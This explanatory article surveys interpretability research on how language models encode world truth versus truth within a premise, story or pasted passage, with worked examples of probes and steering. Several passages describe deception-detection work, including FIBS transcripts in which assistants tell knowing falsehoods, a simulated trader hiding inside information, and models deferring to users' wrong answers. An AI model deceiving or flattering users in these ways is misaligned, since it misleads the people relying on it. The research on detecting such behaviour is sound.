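# How language models represent what is true in a story, a hypothetical or a stated premise

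## World truth, contextual truth and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting what comes next in a very large body of writing. In the process, the weights come to store many facts, which make up the model's stored knowledge (many papers call it parametric knowledge, or memory). The model also uses its context, the text it is currently processing, such as instructions, pasted documents and earlier turns of a conversation. The two usually agree, but a user may supply a premise that contradicts the facts, whether for a story, for a thought experiment or by mistake. Researchers can then examine the model's internal state to see which of the two it reflects.

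A statement's world truth is whether it holds in the real world, and its contextual truth is whether it holds given the story, hypothetical or premise in the context. The two differ in "Suppose the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in Italy." The second sentence is false in the real world, because the tower is in Paris, but given the first sentence, a competent reader accepts the second and rejects "The Eiffel Tower is in France". The supposition about Rome is a supplied premise, a claim that the context presents as true whether or not it is. Because it contradicts the world, the literature also calls it a counterfactual fact. Researchers call this situation a knowledge conflict, because the context and stored knowledge give different answers about which country the tower is in.

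A character's assertion can be false both in the world and in the story. If a dishonest tour guide in the Rome story tells a visitor that the tower is in Spain, it is true in the story that he said so, but what he said is false there too. The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a one-eyed old stockman who boasts that he is duke of everything. In the song, Dave is a liar, and he is duke only within his own boasts. Lewis could not say how to analyse the difference between pretending to be a man who pretends and simply pretending. The same problem arises when someone asks a language model to write as a liar, because each sentence it produces can be labelled true or false relative to the world, the story or the liar's own claims.

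The classic account of what is true in a story comes from Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978). A statement is true in a story if it is true in those worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and which otherwise differ least from a background world. In one version, the background is the actual world, so Sherlock Holmes has a liver although Conan Doyle never mentions it. In the other, it is the world as the story's original community openly believed it to be, so the Sun may go round the Earth in a medieval tale that never says so, an example from Badura and Berto's *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* (2018). If a story puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then, Rome is still in Italy, so the tower is in Italy and not in Paris. Some questions stay open, such as whether Eiffel's company built it in Rome or somebody shipped it there later. Both versions also count too much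 as true. Under the first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) points out, the exact number of hairs on Napoleon's head at Austerlitz becomes a truth of the Holmes stories. Under the second, God exists in every Victorian novel that takes no stance on the matter. Experimenters who want clean labels for contextual truth should therefore use only consequences that nobody would dispute.

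### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

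$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention step, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between positions. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately and often helps recall facts. Since every step is an addition, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the components added to it, ignoring a rescaling step that complicates the sum a little. Researchers can therefore estimate how much any single component contributed.

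An attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel. The head at position $t$ compares a query computed from its own vector with keys computed from the vectors at earlier positions and at its own, turns the comparisons into weights $A_{t,t'}$ that sum to 1, and adds

$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_V h_{t'}$$

to the stream, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices that determine what the head copies and in what form. Suppose the model has read the premise and then "The Eiffel Tower is in". A head at the last position may put most of its weight on the token "Rome" and copy information about it forward. Some heads raise the answer given in the context in this way, and others raise the remembered one.

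After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$, and $W_U h_\ell$ shows which tokens the model would predict if the computation stopped there. For example, "Paris" might lead in the middle layers and "Rome" might overtake it near the end. These readings can mislead because a middle layer may not store its information in the format that the output step uses. They are also only correlational, as Barez and colleagues stress.

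To learn what an activation (any of these internal vectors) causes, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another. For example, they could run "The Eiffel Tower is in" once with the Rome premise and once without it, then copy the output of a single head from the first run into the second. If the second run then ends in "Rome", that head's output carries the premise and affects the answer. Steering is a cruder method in which the researcher adds a vector to the stream, $\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observes how the text changes. A common choice for $v$ is the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text.

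### Truth probes

A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. They collect statements whose truth they know, run each through the model, record the residual stream at one layer and one position (often the last token), and fit a rule. The simplest rule uses nothing but two averages. With $\mu^+$ the mean activation of the true statements and $\mu^-$ that of the false ones,

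$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The line along $\theta$ is the truth direction. The product $\theta^\top x$ measures how far the activation $x$ lies along it, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes that into a score between 0 and 1. (The formula assumes that the researcher has first subtracted the overall mean, so that zero falls between the groups.) The usual alternative is logistic regression, which scores a statement as $p(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$ and searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

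$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Logistic regression looks for whatever separates the training examples best. If some other feature varies in the data and overlaps with truth, it will tilt $w$ to cancel that feature out, and $w$ may then no longer point along truth itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's residual stream has two entries instead of thousands. "Rome is in Italy" gives the activation (1, 0.5) and "Madrid is in Spain" gives (0.5, 1). The false statements "Rome is in Japan" and "Madrid is in Peru" give (−1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1). The mean is (0.75, 0.75) for the true statements and (−0.75, −0.75) for the false ones, so their difference is $\theta$ = (1.5, 1.5). A new statement, "Vienna is in Austria", gives (0.2, 0.6). Its product with $\theta$ is 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.6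 = 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three true statements score 2.25, 1.2 and −0.3, and two false ones score 0.3 and −2.25, the true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC does not depend on where the cut-off between "true" and "false" lies. This helps because a cut-off that suits one kind of text often fails on another. When every test statement follows a premise that reverses its truth value, an AUROC of 0.9 against contextual truth is exactly 0.1 against world truth, so a result far below 0.5 is as informative as one far above it.

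*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) set the pattern for this research. Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of short, uncontroversial statements, including 1,496 about the locations of cities, and recorded the layer-13 activations of LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, at each statement's closing full stop. Probes trained only on number comparisons still classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with at least 92% accuracy. Such probes might detect probable text instead of true text. But likely text can be false. For example, the model's top continuation of "China is not a country in" was "Asia". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did poorly at classifying truth wherever likelihood and truth diverged.

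The direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one that separated their negations, and training on both kinds of statement improved transfer to other topics. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler later found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, in which a separate direction marks whether a statement is affirmative or negated. A single "truth direction" is therefore a useful simplification.

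Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. Their prompts listed translations, each followed by a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, and left the last verdict for the model. Patching pointed to a small group of activations over the end of the clause, in layers 7 to 13, as the likely place where the model stores the statement's truth value. They then added the truth vector to those activations while the model processed false statements. They measured the effect as

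$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-},$$

where $PD$ is the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, averaged over true statements ($PD^+$), false statements ($PD^-$) or false statements under the intervention ($PD^-_*$). At 0 the vector does nothing, and at 1 the model treats false statements just as it treats true ones. The difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.95. Subtracting it from true statements scored 1.41 on the matching measure and swung the average verdict from TRUE with 77% probability to FALSE with 92%. That is strong evidence that the direction matters, with one blemish. A difference-of-means vector from merely likely and unlikely text scored 0.61 and 0.60 in the two tests. (The logistic version managed only 0.01 and 0.10.) Some of what these vectors do is evidently not specific to truth.

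### What a premise might do to the truth direction

None of those statements came with a premise, so world truth and contextual truth coincided for all of them and a probe could have learned either. Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded cases such as a model answering a question incorrectly on request. To find out what the direction tracks, an experimenter has to test statements that are true in one sense and false in the other, and there are three possible outcomes.

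The truth direction may follow the context. In that case, after the Rome premise, "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" would be represented among the true statements, say at (0.8, 0.8) in the invented model, and the old probe would score it $\sigma(2.4)$, about 0.92. A lie detector built on such a probe would miss any falsehood that the context had set up.

The direction may instead track stored knowledge. The statement is then at (−0.8, −0.8) and scores 0.08, even if the model answers every later question as though the tower were in Rome.

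It may also be possible to read the two kinds of truth separately. Suppose the first coordinate represents world truth and the second contextual truth, so the statement is now at (−0.8, 0.8). The old probe adds the two coordinates, which cancel, so its product is 0 and its score 0.5. The activation contains both answers, though the score could be mistaken for a sign of an unclear representation or a broken probe. Training on all four combinations of world and contextual truth solves this. Under the Rome premise, "Rome is in Italy" is true both in the world and in context, "The Eiffel Tower is in France" only in the world, "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" only in context, and "The Eiffel Tower is in Japan" in neither. Suppose their activations are (0.75, 0.75), (0.75, −0.75), (−0.75, 0.75) and (−0.75, −0.75). Sorting them by world truth gives the direction (1.5, 0), and sorting them by contextual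 truth gives (0, 1.5). With these two probes, the activation at (−0.8, 0.8) scores 0.23 for world truth and 0.77 for contextual truth.

Real models may be less tidy, following the context in their late layers and stored knowledge in their middle ones. The direction that separates true from false statements can also rotate when context is added. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) studies this rotation because earlier work had mostly asked whether existing probes still worked in new settings. If the direction has rotated, an existing probe fails, although a new one trained on text with premises might separate the statements perfectly. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone. The choice of labels also matters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) notes that faithfully following a false passage is acceptable when the experimenter is grading grounding in the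 context, but an error when grading factual correctness.

### What a probe reading does not settle

A probe's high accuracy shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that any later layer uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) gives an example from models that write rhyming verse. A probe may find the rhyme in the activation at a line break simply because attention there has copied it from the rhyme word, even if no later step uses it. Similarly, in the tower example, attention may carry both "Rome" and "Italy" to the end of the sentence, and a probe meant to detect contextual truth could instead be detecting the familiar pairing of those two words.

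Barez and colleagues describe several checks on a probe. A researcher can train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's, which corrects for the probe's capacity to fit arbitrary labels. The researcher can also delete the probe's direction $w$ from the activation $h$, $\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A change means the model was probably using something along that direction. The absence of a change doesn't rule this out, since the same information may survive elsewhere. Successful steering is evidence of causal influence, but the added vector may also shift other features.

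A truth direction can also depend on the layer and prompt used to find it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that results depend heavily on the layer, and that asking the model to judge correctness changes the geometry of the directions. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrapped the same task text in 36 combinations of wording and built a difference-of-means direction from each. Two directions built from the same wording but different items were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37. Those experiments studied a model's awareness of being tested, so the figures do not carry over to truth. But many truth probes use the same method, so a probe built on "Suppose that…" may well differ from one built on "In this story…".

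Belief is harder still to measure. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using their simple statements, since a probe that had learned common belief would score "Rome is in Italy" just as highly as one that had learned truth. Before calling a probe's reading a belief, one would at least want the model to rely on the same information when it answers questions, draws inferences and acts. A score of 0.92 for "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" could equally come from a model that has accepted the premise as fact or from one that is only keeping track of what the user asked it to suppose.

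## A passage that agrees or conflicts with what the model knows

When an assistant looks something up, software retrieves a document and pastes it into the model's context, where it serves as a supplied premise. The document usually agrees with the model's stored knowledge but sometimes conflicts with it. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Shivam Adarsh, Maria Maistro and Christina Lioma of the University of Copenhagen measured how such a passage affects the difference between "true" and "false" inside a model.

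### Four prompts for each statement

For every statement they wrote four prompts. Two instruct the model to support the statement and two to refute it, and one prompt of each pair includes a relevant passage. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes anything. Whether the statement is true then settles which completion is the true one, since supporting a true statement and refuting a false one both count as true. The truth vector for statement $k$ at a given layer is the difference

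$$v_k = a_{k,\text{True}} - a_{k,\text{False}},$$

which they computed once without the passage ($v_{k,nc}$) and once with it ($v_{k,c}$). Two numbers compare the results, an angle and a relative magnitude:

$$\varphi_k = \arccos\frac{v_{k,c}\cdot v_{k,nc}}{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert\,\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert}, \qquad r_k = \frac{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert^2}.$$

They then averaged both over all the statements in a dataset.

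As an invented example, suppose the activations for the true and false completions are (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) without a passage, and (1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5) with one. Subtracting false from true gives the truth vectors (2, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). The cosine between them is 3/(2 × 2.12) ≈ 0.71, so the angle is 45°. The relative magnitude is the ratio of their squared lengths, 4.5/4 = 1.125, so the true and false activations are only 6% further apart with the passage. A probe that measures along the old direction, (2, 0), still works, but a little less clearly, because the gap along that direction shrinks from 2 to 1.5. At 90° the gap would be zero, and beyond 90° the probe would score the false completion above the true one.

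Adarsh and colleagues ran this on four fairly small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B) and eight datasets. Three of the datasets consist of fact-checks, and a fourth has claims about films, with a synopsis as the passage. Two more pair companies with lobbying bills they might care about, and the passage describes the bill in one and the company in the other. The last two are the halves of ConflictQA, a synthetic dataset and the most useful for studying knowledge conflicts. The passage agrees with the model's stored knowledge in ConflictQA-Parametric and contradicts it in ConflictQA-Counter.

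### Three phases across the layers

In the early layers the two truth vectors are nearly perpendicular. In Llama and Mistral the angle between them starts to fall around layer 9 and is smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models it stays high until layers 14 to 16 and is smallest between layers 20 and 25. The angle never reaches zero, and after its minimum it levels off on most datasets and rises again on a few.

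The right angle in the first layers is probably less interesting than it looks. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's residual stream are nearly always within three degrees of perpendicular. The probes that Adarsh and colleagues trained on those layers were also usually poor at classifying truth, so there may be no truth vector yet for a passage to rotate.

The relative magnitude tends to peak in the middle layers and then decline. At the final layer, it was significantly above 1 for Llama on seven of the eight datasets, with a high of 1.34 (a 16% increase in distance). Results for the other models were mixed. Mistral's values ranged from 0.85 on political fact-checks to 1.18 on one of the lobbying datasets.

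Any extra text might rotate the vector, so the researchers compared the real passages with five kinds of irrelevant text: random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, random Wikipedia paragraphs, and passages shuffled between statements. On the political claims, the relevant passage turned the vector by 12 to 14 degrees more than irrelevant text did in Llama, and by 18 to 21 degrees more in Mistral. In Qwen and SmolLM, a relevant passage mostly changed the vector's length instead. The suggested reason is that smaller models have fewer dimensions and so less room to give each context its own direction. That's a guess, since the four models come from four developers and differ in more than size. On the lobbying data, where the legal text is extremely hard to read, relevant passages often had no more effect than irrelevant text.

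The angle was consistently larger on ConflictQA-Counter than on ConflictQA-Parametric, and in Llama, Mistral and Qwen it kept growing in the later layers when the passage contradicted stored knowledge. Adarsh and colleagues suspect that attention heads carrying the remembered answer compete in those layers with heads carrying the supplied one. The table gives their final-layer figures. "Extra angle" is the angle with a statement's own passage minus the angle with another statement's passage.

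| Model | Extra angle, contradicting passage | Extra angle, agreeing passage | Relative magnitude, contradicting | Relative magnitude, agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +13.0° | −10.3° | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | +12.5° | +0.1° | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8° | −9.1° | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +2.0° | −1.8° | 1.26 | 1.16 |

In Llama, a passage that repeats what the model already knows disturbs the truth vector less than an unrelated passage does, and a passage that contradicts what it knows disturbs the vector much more. Qwen is the exception, because a contradicting passage rotated its truth vector no more than an unrelated one did, although the paper's text describes the effect as consistent across all four models.

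Two things weaken the ConflictQA result. First, the dataset was built around what larger models know, so a passage meant to contradict stored knowledge may not contradict anything a 3-billion-parameter model learned. Second, the analysis keeps only the statements for which the model followed all four prompts, so Llama's angles come only from those cases. With a passage present, Llama followed the instruction in 51% of cases on ConflictQA-Counter and 41% on ConflictQA-Parametric. The lower rate on ConflictQA-Parametric may be because it is harder to get a model to contradict its memory and the passage at once.

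### Truth or the instructed side

The truth vector has a more basic problem. The two prompts behind each pair of activations give different instructions, "support" or "refute", so the difference between the activations includes whatever the model represents about the instructed choice, as well as any representation of the completion as true.

The angle and magnitude measure how a passage changes the difference between being told to support a statement and being told to refute it. The true/false labels don't affect either number. If a statement is labelled false instead of true, its truth vector changes sign both with and without the passage, so the angle between $-v_{k,c}$ and $-v_{k,nc}$ is the same as the angle between $v_{k,c}$ and $v_{k,nc}$, and the lengths don't change either. Someone who labelled each statement by tossing a coin would get exactly the same angles and magnitudes.

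That difference could still include a truth component. Suppose the instructed side contributes 2 along one axis and truth contributes 1 along another, so that the vector without a passage is (2, 1). An agreeing passage leaves it unchanged. If the model accepts a contradicting passage, only the truth component reverses, which gives (2, −1). The cosine between the two vectors is then 3/5 and the angle 53°. We would therefore expect the larger angle on ConflictQA-Counter if contextual truth followed the passage while the instructed choice stayed the same. But we would also expect it if the model represented "argue against the evidence in front of you" differently from "argue against what you remember", with no change in truth. Probes are open to the same confusion. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes one that scored an AUROC of 0.006 on truth after training on examples where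 truth and the prescribed answer always coincided.

The steering check in *How Context Shapes Truth* is better evidence because it does use the labels. The researchers built a difference-of-means steering vector from the true and false completions in 80% of the data, then added it while the model processed the remaining prompts. With a passage present, and at the best layer and strength, this switched the answer in every test prompt for Llama, Mistral and SmolLM on all eight datasets. For Qwen, the rate ranged from 11% on ConflictQA-Counter to 100% on ConflictQA-Parametric. A vector that just meant "yes" could turn a false completion into a true one only when the statement is true, so rates of 100% are hard to explain that way in any dataset with a fair mix of true and false statements. The most effective layers were generally those in which the angle was falling.

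Neither the angle nor the magnitude reliably predicts the model's answers. The angle correlated weakly with the change in the probabilities of "True" and "False" in every model. The magnitude's correlation with that change reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle layers on some datasets and disappeared on others.

### Probes trained on bare facts

If the angle stays well below 90° in the middle layers, a probe that learned truth from bare statements should still work when a passage comes first. Yuntai Bao and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four kinds of probe on short statements such as "Thallium has the symbol Tl", using layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their scatter. They then applied the probes to three tasks where the prompt supplies the knowledge. SciQ has science questions with a supporting text,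 BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage, and XSum has one-sentence summaries of news articles, which they paired with summaries that annotators had marked as hallucinated.

They conclude that the probes transfer to all three, and that accuracy generally improves when the prompt includes the answer options or a few worked examples. As a control, they trained the same probes on a copy of the model with random weights. Those probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for probes on the real model, so the truth direction was not an artifact of training the probes.

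Bao and colleagues set a low bar for transfer, though, in their tests on negated and combined statements, where they count any AUROC above 0.5 (chance level) as success. Their trivia experiment, which involves no passage, gives a better idea of how useful a transferred probe is. The model's sampled answers were right 55% of the time. The probe accepted 80% of them, and 64% of those it accepted were right. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

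In contrast, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes generally fail on new tasks, though they do better on some pairs of tasks than others. The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement, since that paper compares probes at the last layer and Bao's team used a middle one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows how much the layer can matter. Probes trained on the simplest facts were nearly perfect on those facts from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they misclassified almost all the negated versions. They handled negation properly only from the middle layers.

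Even perfect transfer to SciQ and BoolQ would not show that the probe tracks the passage. The passages in these datasets are accurate, so the answer faithful to the passage is also the correct one. For example, a model may well know that compounds that accept electrons are called "oxidants", the answer to one SciQ question, without reading the passage. A probe could therefore do well on such questions by detecting only stored knowledge or only contextual truth.

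Distinguishing faithfulness from correctness requires a false passage. If a passage states that the salmon is a mammal, "The salmon is a mammal" is faithful to it but incorrect, and the reverse is true of "The salmon is a fish." Bao and colleagues point out the distinction, but none of their three tasks tests the probe on a false passage.

XSum comes closest to separating what a passage says from what the model knows, because few models will remember details such as how far Rory McIlroy was behind the leaders after the third round of one Turkish tournament. But a summary can add a true fact that the article never mentions, which makes it unfaithful but correct. The good and bad summaries also come from different collections, so a probe might pick up differences in style.

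### Falsehoods that only the transcript reveals

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger collection of cases in which the context determines what is true. Its dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, each labelled for whether the assistant's final reply contains a knowing falsehood. In the dataset, a falsehood is contextual if the reply contradicts clear evidence earlier in the transcript. In one example, the user pastes a description of a desk lamp with a 150-watt bulb and the assistant insists on 100 watts. Nobody could label that reply from general knowledge. A falsehood is introspective if the label depends on what the particular model believes.

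Their definition of belief works poorly when the context conflicts with what the model knows. A model counts as believing a claim if the context contains clear evidence for it, or if the model must have absorbed it in training. By this definition, a model given a convincing document about the Eiffel Tower's move to Rome believes both that the tower is in Rome and that it is in Paris, so either answer is a knowing falsehood. The AI judges that checked the labels had more practical instructions, which were to check each claim against the conversation first and to treat a reply that accurately reports what a source claimed as truthful, even if the claim is false.

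In 39,250 FIBS transcripts, the final reply is stock text, such as "Yes, I was being straight with you", which is false after a deceptive answer and true after an honest one, so a probe has to use the context to tell which it is. On 5,000 held-out transcripts, linear probes that read one token at one layer of Qwen3.5-397B had an average AUROC of 0.925, while a small transformer that read six layers across the whole final exchange reached 0.998. So the activations contain nearly all of the information, but a single direction at a single token misses some of it. These scores don't isolate the cases that depend on a passage, because they pool all 28 sources of transcripts, and some of the sources involve well-known facts (one assistant claims that the sloth is the fastest animal in the world).

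Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction from Bao's team. They trained probes on data where the transcript mostly determines what is true, then tested them where it does not. For the test, they asked models developed in China politically sensitive questions, on which such models are known to make false statements. All four kinds of probe separated deceptive answers from truthful ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. The well-known facts in the probes' training data may have helped too. A cleaner test would leave out the trivia, medical and general-knowledge questions and train only on the pasted documents and tool results.

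## Facts that hold only in a well-known story

Language models learn famous stories in training, so they can complete "Frodo carried the One Ring to" without a passage from the book in the prompt. The completed sentence, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", describes no real event, but anyone who knows *The Lord of the Rings* will call it true. Lewis treated such sentences as short for longer ones that begin "In such-and-such fiction", and the longer sentence states an ordinary fact about a book. So a model that represents the Frodo sentence in the same way as "Paris is in France" does not necessarily represent hobbits as real.

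### Five kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compares fictional truth with logical, empirical, ethical and definitional truth. In its dataset, FLEED, "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is an empirical truth and "A triangle has three sides" is a definitional one. The ethical part has 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an older collection, and each of the other parts has about 1,200 statements, half of them true. The team had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write true statements and then turn them into false ones, and they removed poor or ambiguous items by hand. Some false statements add "not" ("Peter Pan cannot fly"), some change a quantity (Marty McFly travels to the year 3000 instead of 1955), and some substitute wrong information (Captain America's real name is Tony Stark).

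Except in the ethical part, the prompt was always "Please tell me a fact", and the statement was the assistant's reply. Ying's team ran these through Llama 3.3 70B, averaged the residual stream at layer 33 over the reply's tokens, and trained logistic regression probes on the result. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of the kind it had trained on. The probes also transferred well between all five kinds. One trained on definitions, for instance, scored 0.99 on empirical facts, and transfer was similarly strong between fictional and empirical truth. Judged by these probes, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" does look like an ordinary fact.

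The conditions favoured transfer, because the team chose the layer and type of probe that transferred best between these same kinds of truth. Some of the false items in every kind also contain "not" or "never", which a probe could learn to treat as a sign of falsehood, although the items with substituted information partly guard against that.

These results seem to clash with *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, which found truth directions for different tasks to be nearly perpendicular. Ying and colleagues found the same thing when they measured the angle in the usual way. The cosine between two probes' directions was close to zero for most pairs, even pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Their explanation is that activations vary along fewer than 100 or so of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama's residual stream. A probe's weights on the remaining dimensions hardly affect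 its scores, but they do affect the cosine. The team therefore weighted the comparison by how much the test data vary in each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose that two probes have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and that the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is 0, a right angle. The weighted one is (100 − 0.01)/(100 + 0.01), or 0.9998, because both probes are in effect reading the first coordinate. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer and the ordinary one 56%. So a right angle between two truth directions is poor evidence that they track different things. The earlier paper also found that probes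 failed to transfer, though, and a better way of measuring angles can't explain that away.

### Shared directions and separate ones

Good transfer shows that fictional and empirical truth share some direction, but fiction could also have its own. To look for one, Ying's team trained a probe on all the kinds of truth together, along with several datasets of lies, and then removed that probe's direction from every activation. A new probe trained on what remained gave a direction perpendicular to the first. Five rounds of this gave five directions that work across all the datasets. The best one's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a dataset in which a simulated trader hides its use of inside information.

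The team next removed directions that only some of the datasets share. Three of these were shared across fictional, logical, empirical and definitional truth, and six more across all of those except logical truth. They then trained probes on one kind of truth at a time, using what remained. These probes still accurately classified statements of the kind they were trained on, but were near chance on the others.

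In an idealised example, an activation has three entries. The first marks truth of any kind, the second marks only fictional truth, and the third marks only truth about the world. The Frodo sentence is at (1, 1, 0) and "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is at (1, 0, 1). False statements have the same values with the signs reversed. Setting the first entry to zero leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A probe trained on fiction now reads the second entry, which is 0 for every statement about the world, so it does no better than chance on those statements.

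A second method, LEACE, supports the same conclusion. It deletes all the information a linear probe could use to make a particular distinction. The team applied it to each kind of truth in turn and trained new probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, while probes for the other kinds did as well as before on their own statements. A probe could still separate true from false statements about fiction after the linear information about empirical truth was erased, so Llama does not seem to use a single representation of truth for both. However, a direction that works only on fiction may not represent truth in fiction, because it could reflect any other difference between the true and false items in that one set of 1,200.

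Ying and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect answers, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They added one direction at a time while the model processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The shared direction lowered it by 0.07. They suspect that the shared direction mixes factual truth with the model's tendency to agree with users. Both effects are small and change the model's confidence without reliably flipping its answers. The questions tested ordinary factual knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the fictional direction when someone asks about a novel.

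### Pretending to be dishonest

In another test, Ying's team put the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before true and false statements from an earlier collection. Only the false statements follow this instruction, so the team labeled the true ones as lies and trained a probe on these reversed labels. The probe's AUROC on the ordinary FLEED statements was about 0.28, well below chance.

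Because the labels were reversed, the probe would score near 0 on ordinary statements if the pretence had no effect on how the model represents truth, since it would have learned the truth direction backwards. If the pretence completely swapped the representations of true and false statements, the two reversals would cancel and the score would be near 1. A score of 0.28 against the reversed labels is 0.72 against world truth, so the probe did pick up world truth, though not very well.

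In the other direction, ordinary truth probes trained on FLEED scored only about 0.55 on statements made under the pretence, so they are almost useless there. The information is still present, since a probe trained inside the pretence separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

FLEED probes also did badly when the model switched from its own answer to a wrong one the user had suggested. On these cases, probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.62 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.74 in its base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant.

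A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, and Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a general truth direction. But along that direction, true statements must score above false ones in ordinary use and below them under the pretence, so it doesn't represent truth about the world. It seems closer to representing whether a statement is what the conversation calls for, which is also what made the "support" and "refute" prompts in *How Context Shapes Truth* hard to interpret.

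### Stories that contradict the world

The fictional part of FLEED can't separate contextual truth from world truth, because most of its items do not contradict anything in the world. Saying that Steve Rogers is Captain America, for example, conflicts with no fact about a real person. A probe could do well on these items by detecting whether a statement agrees with familiar text. Marks and Tegmark showed that likelihood was a poor guide to the truth of simple facts, but they did not test fiction, where likelihood and truth are much harder to separate. The Frodo sentence is true precisely because Tolkien wrote it and thousands of others repeated it.

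As with the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the test needs a story that contradicts the real world. In Philip K. Dick's 1962 novel *The Man in the High Castle*, the Axis powers won the Second World War. Four statements cover all the combinations of true or false in the novel and true or false in the real world.

| Statement | In the novel | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Japan is in Asia | True | True |
| Germany and Japan won the Second World War | True | False |
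| Germany surrendered in May 1945 | False | True |
| Brazil conquered Germany | False | False |

An experimenter would tell the model that the statements are about the novel, then score them with a probe trained on ordinary facts. The middle two rows matter most. A probe that tracks what is true in the novel would score the Axis victory higher than the surrender.

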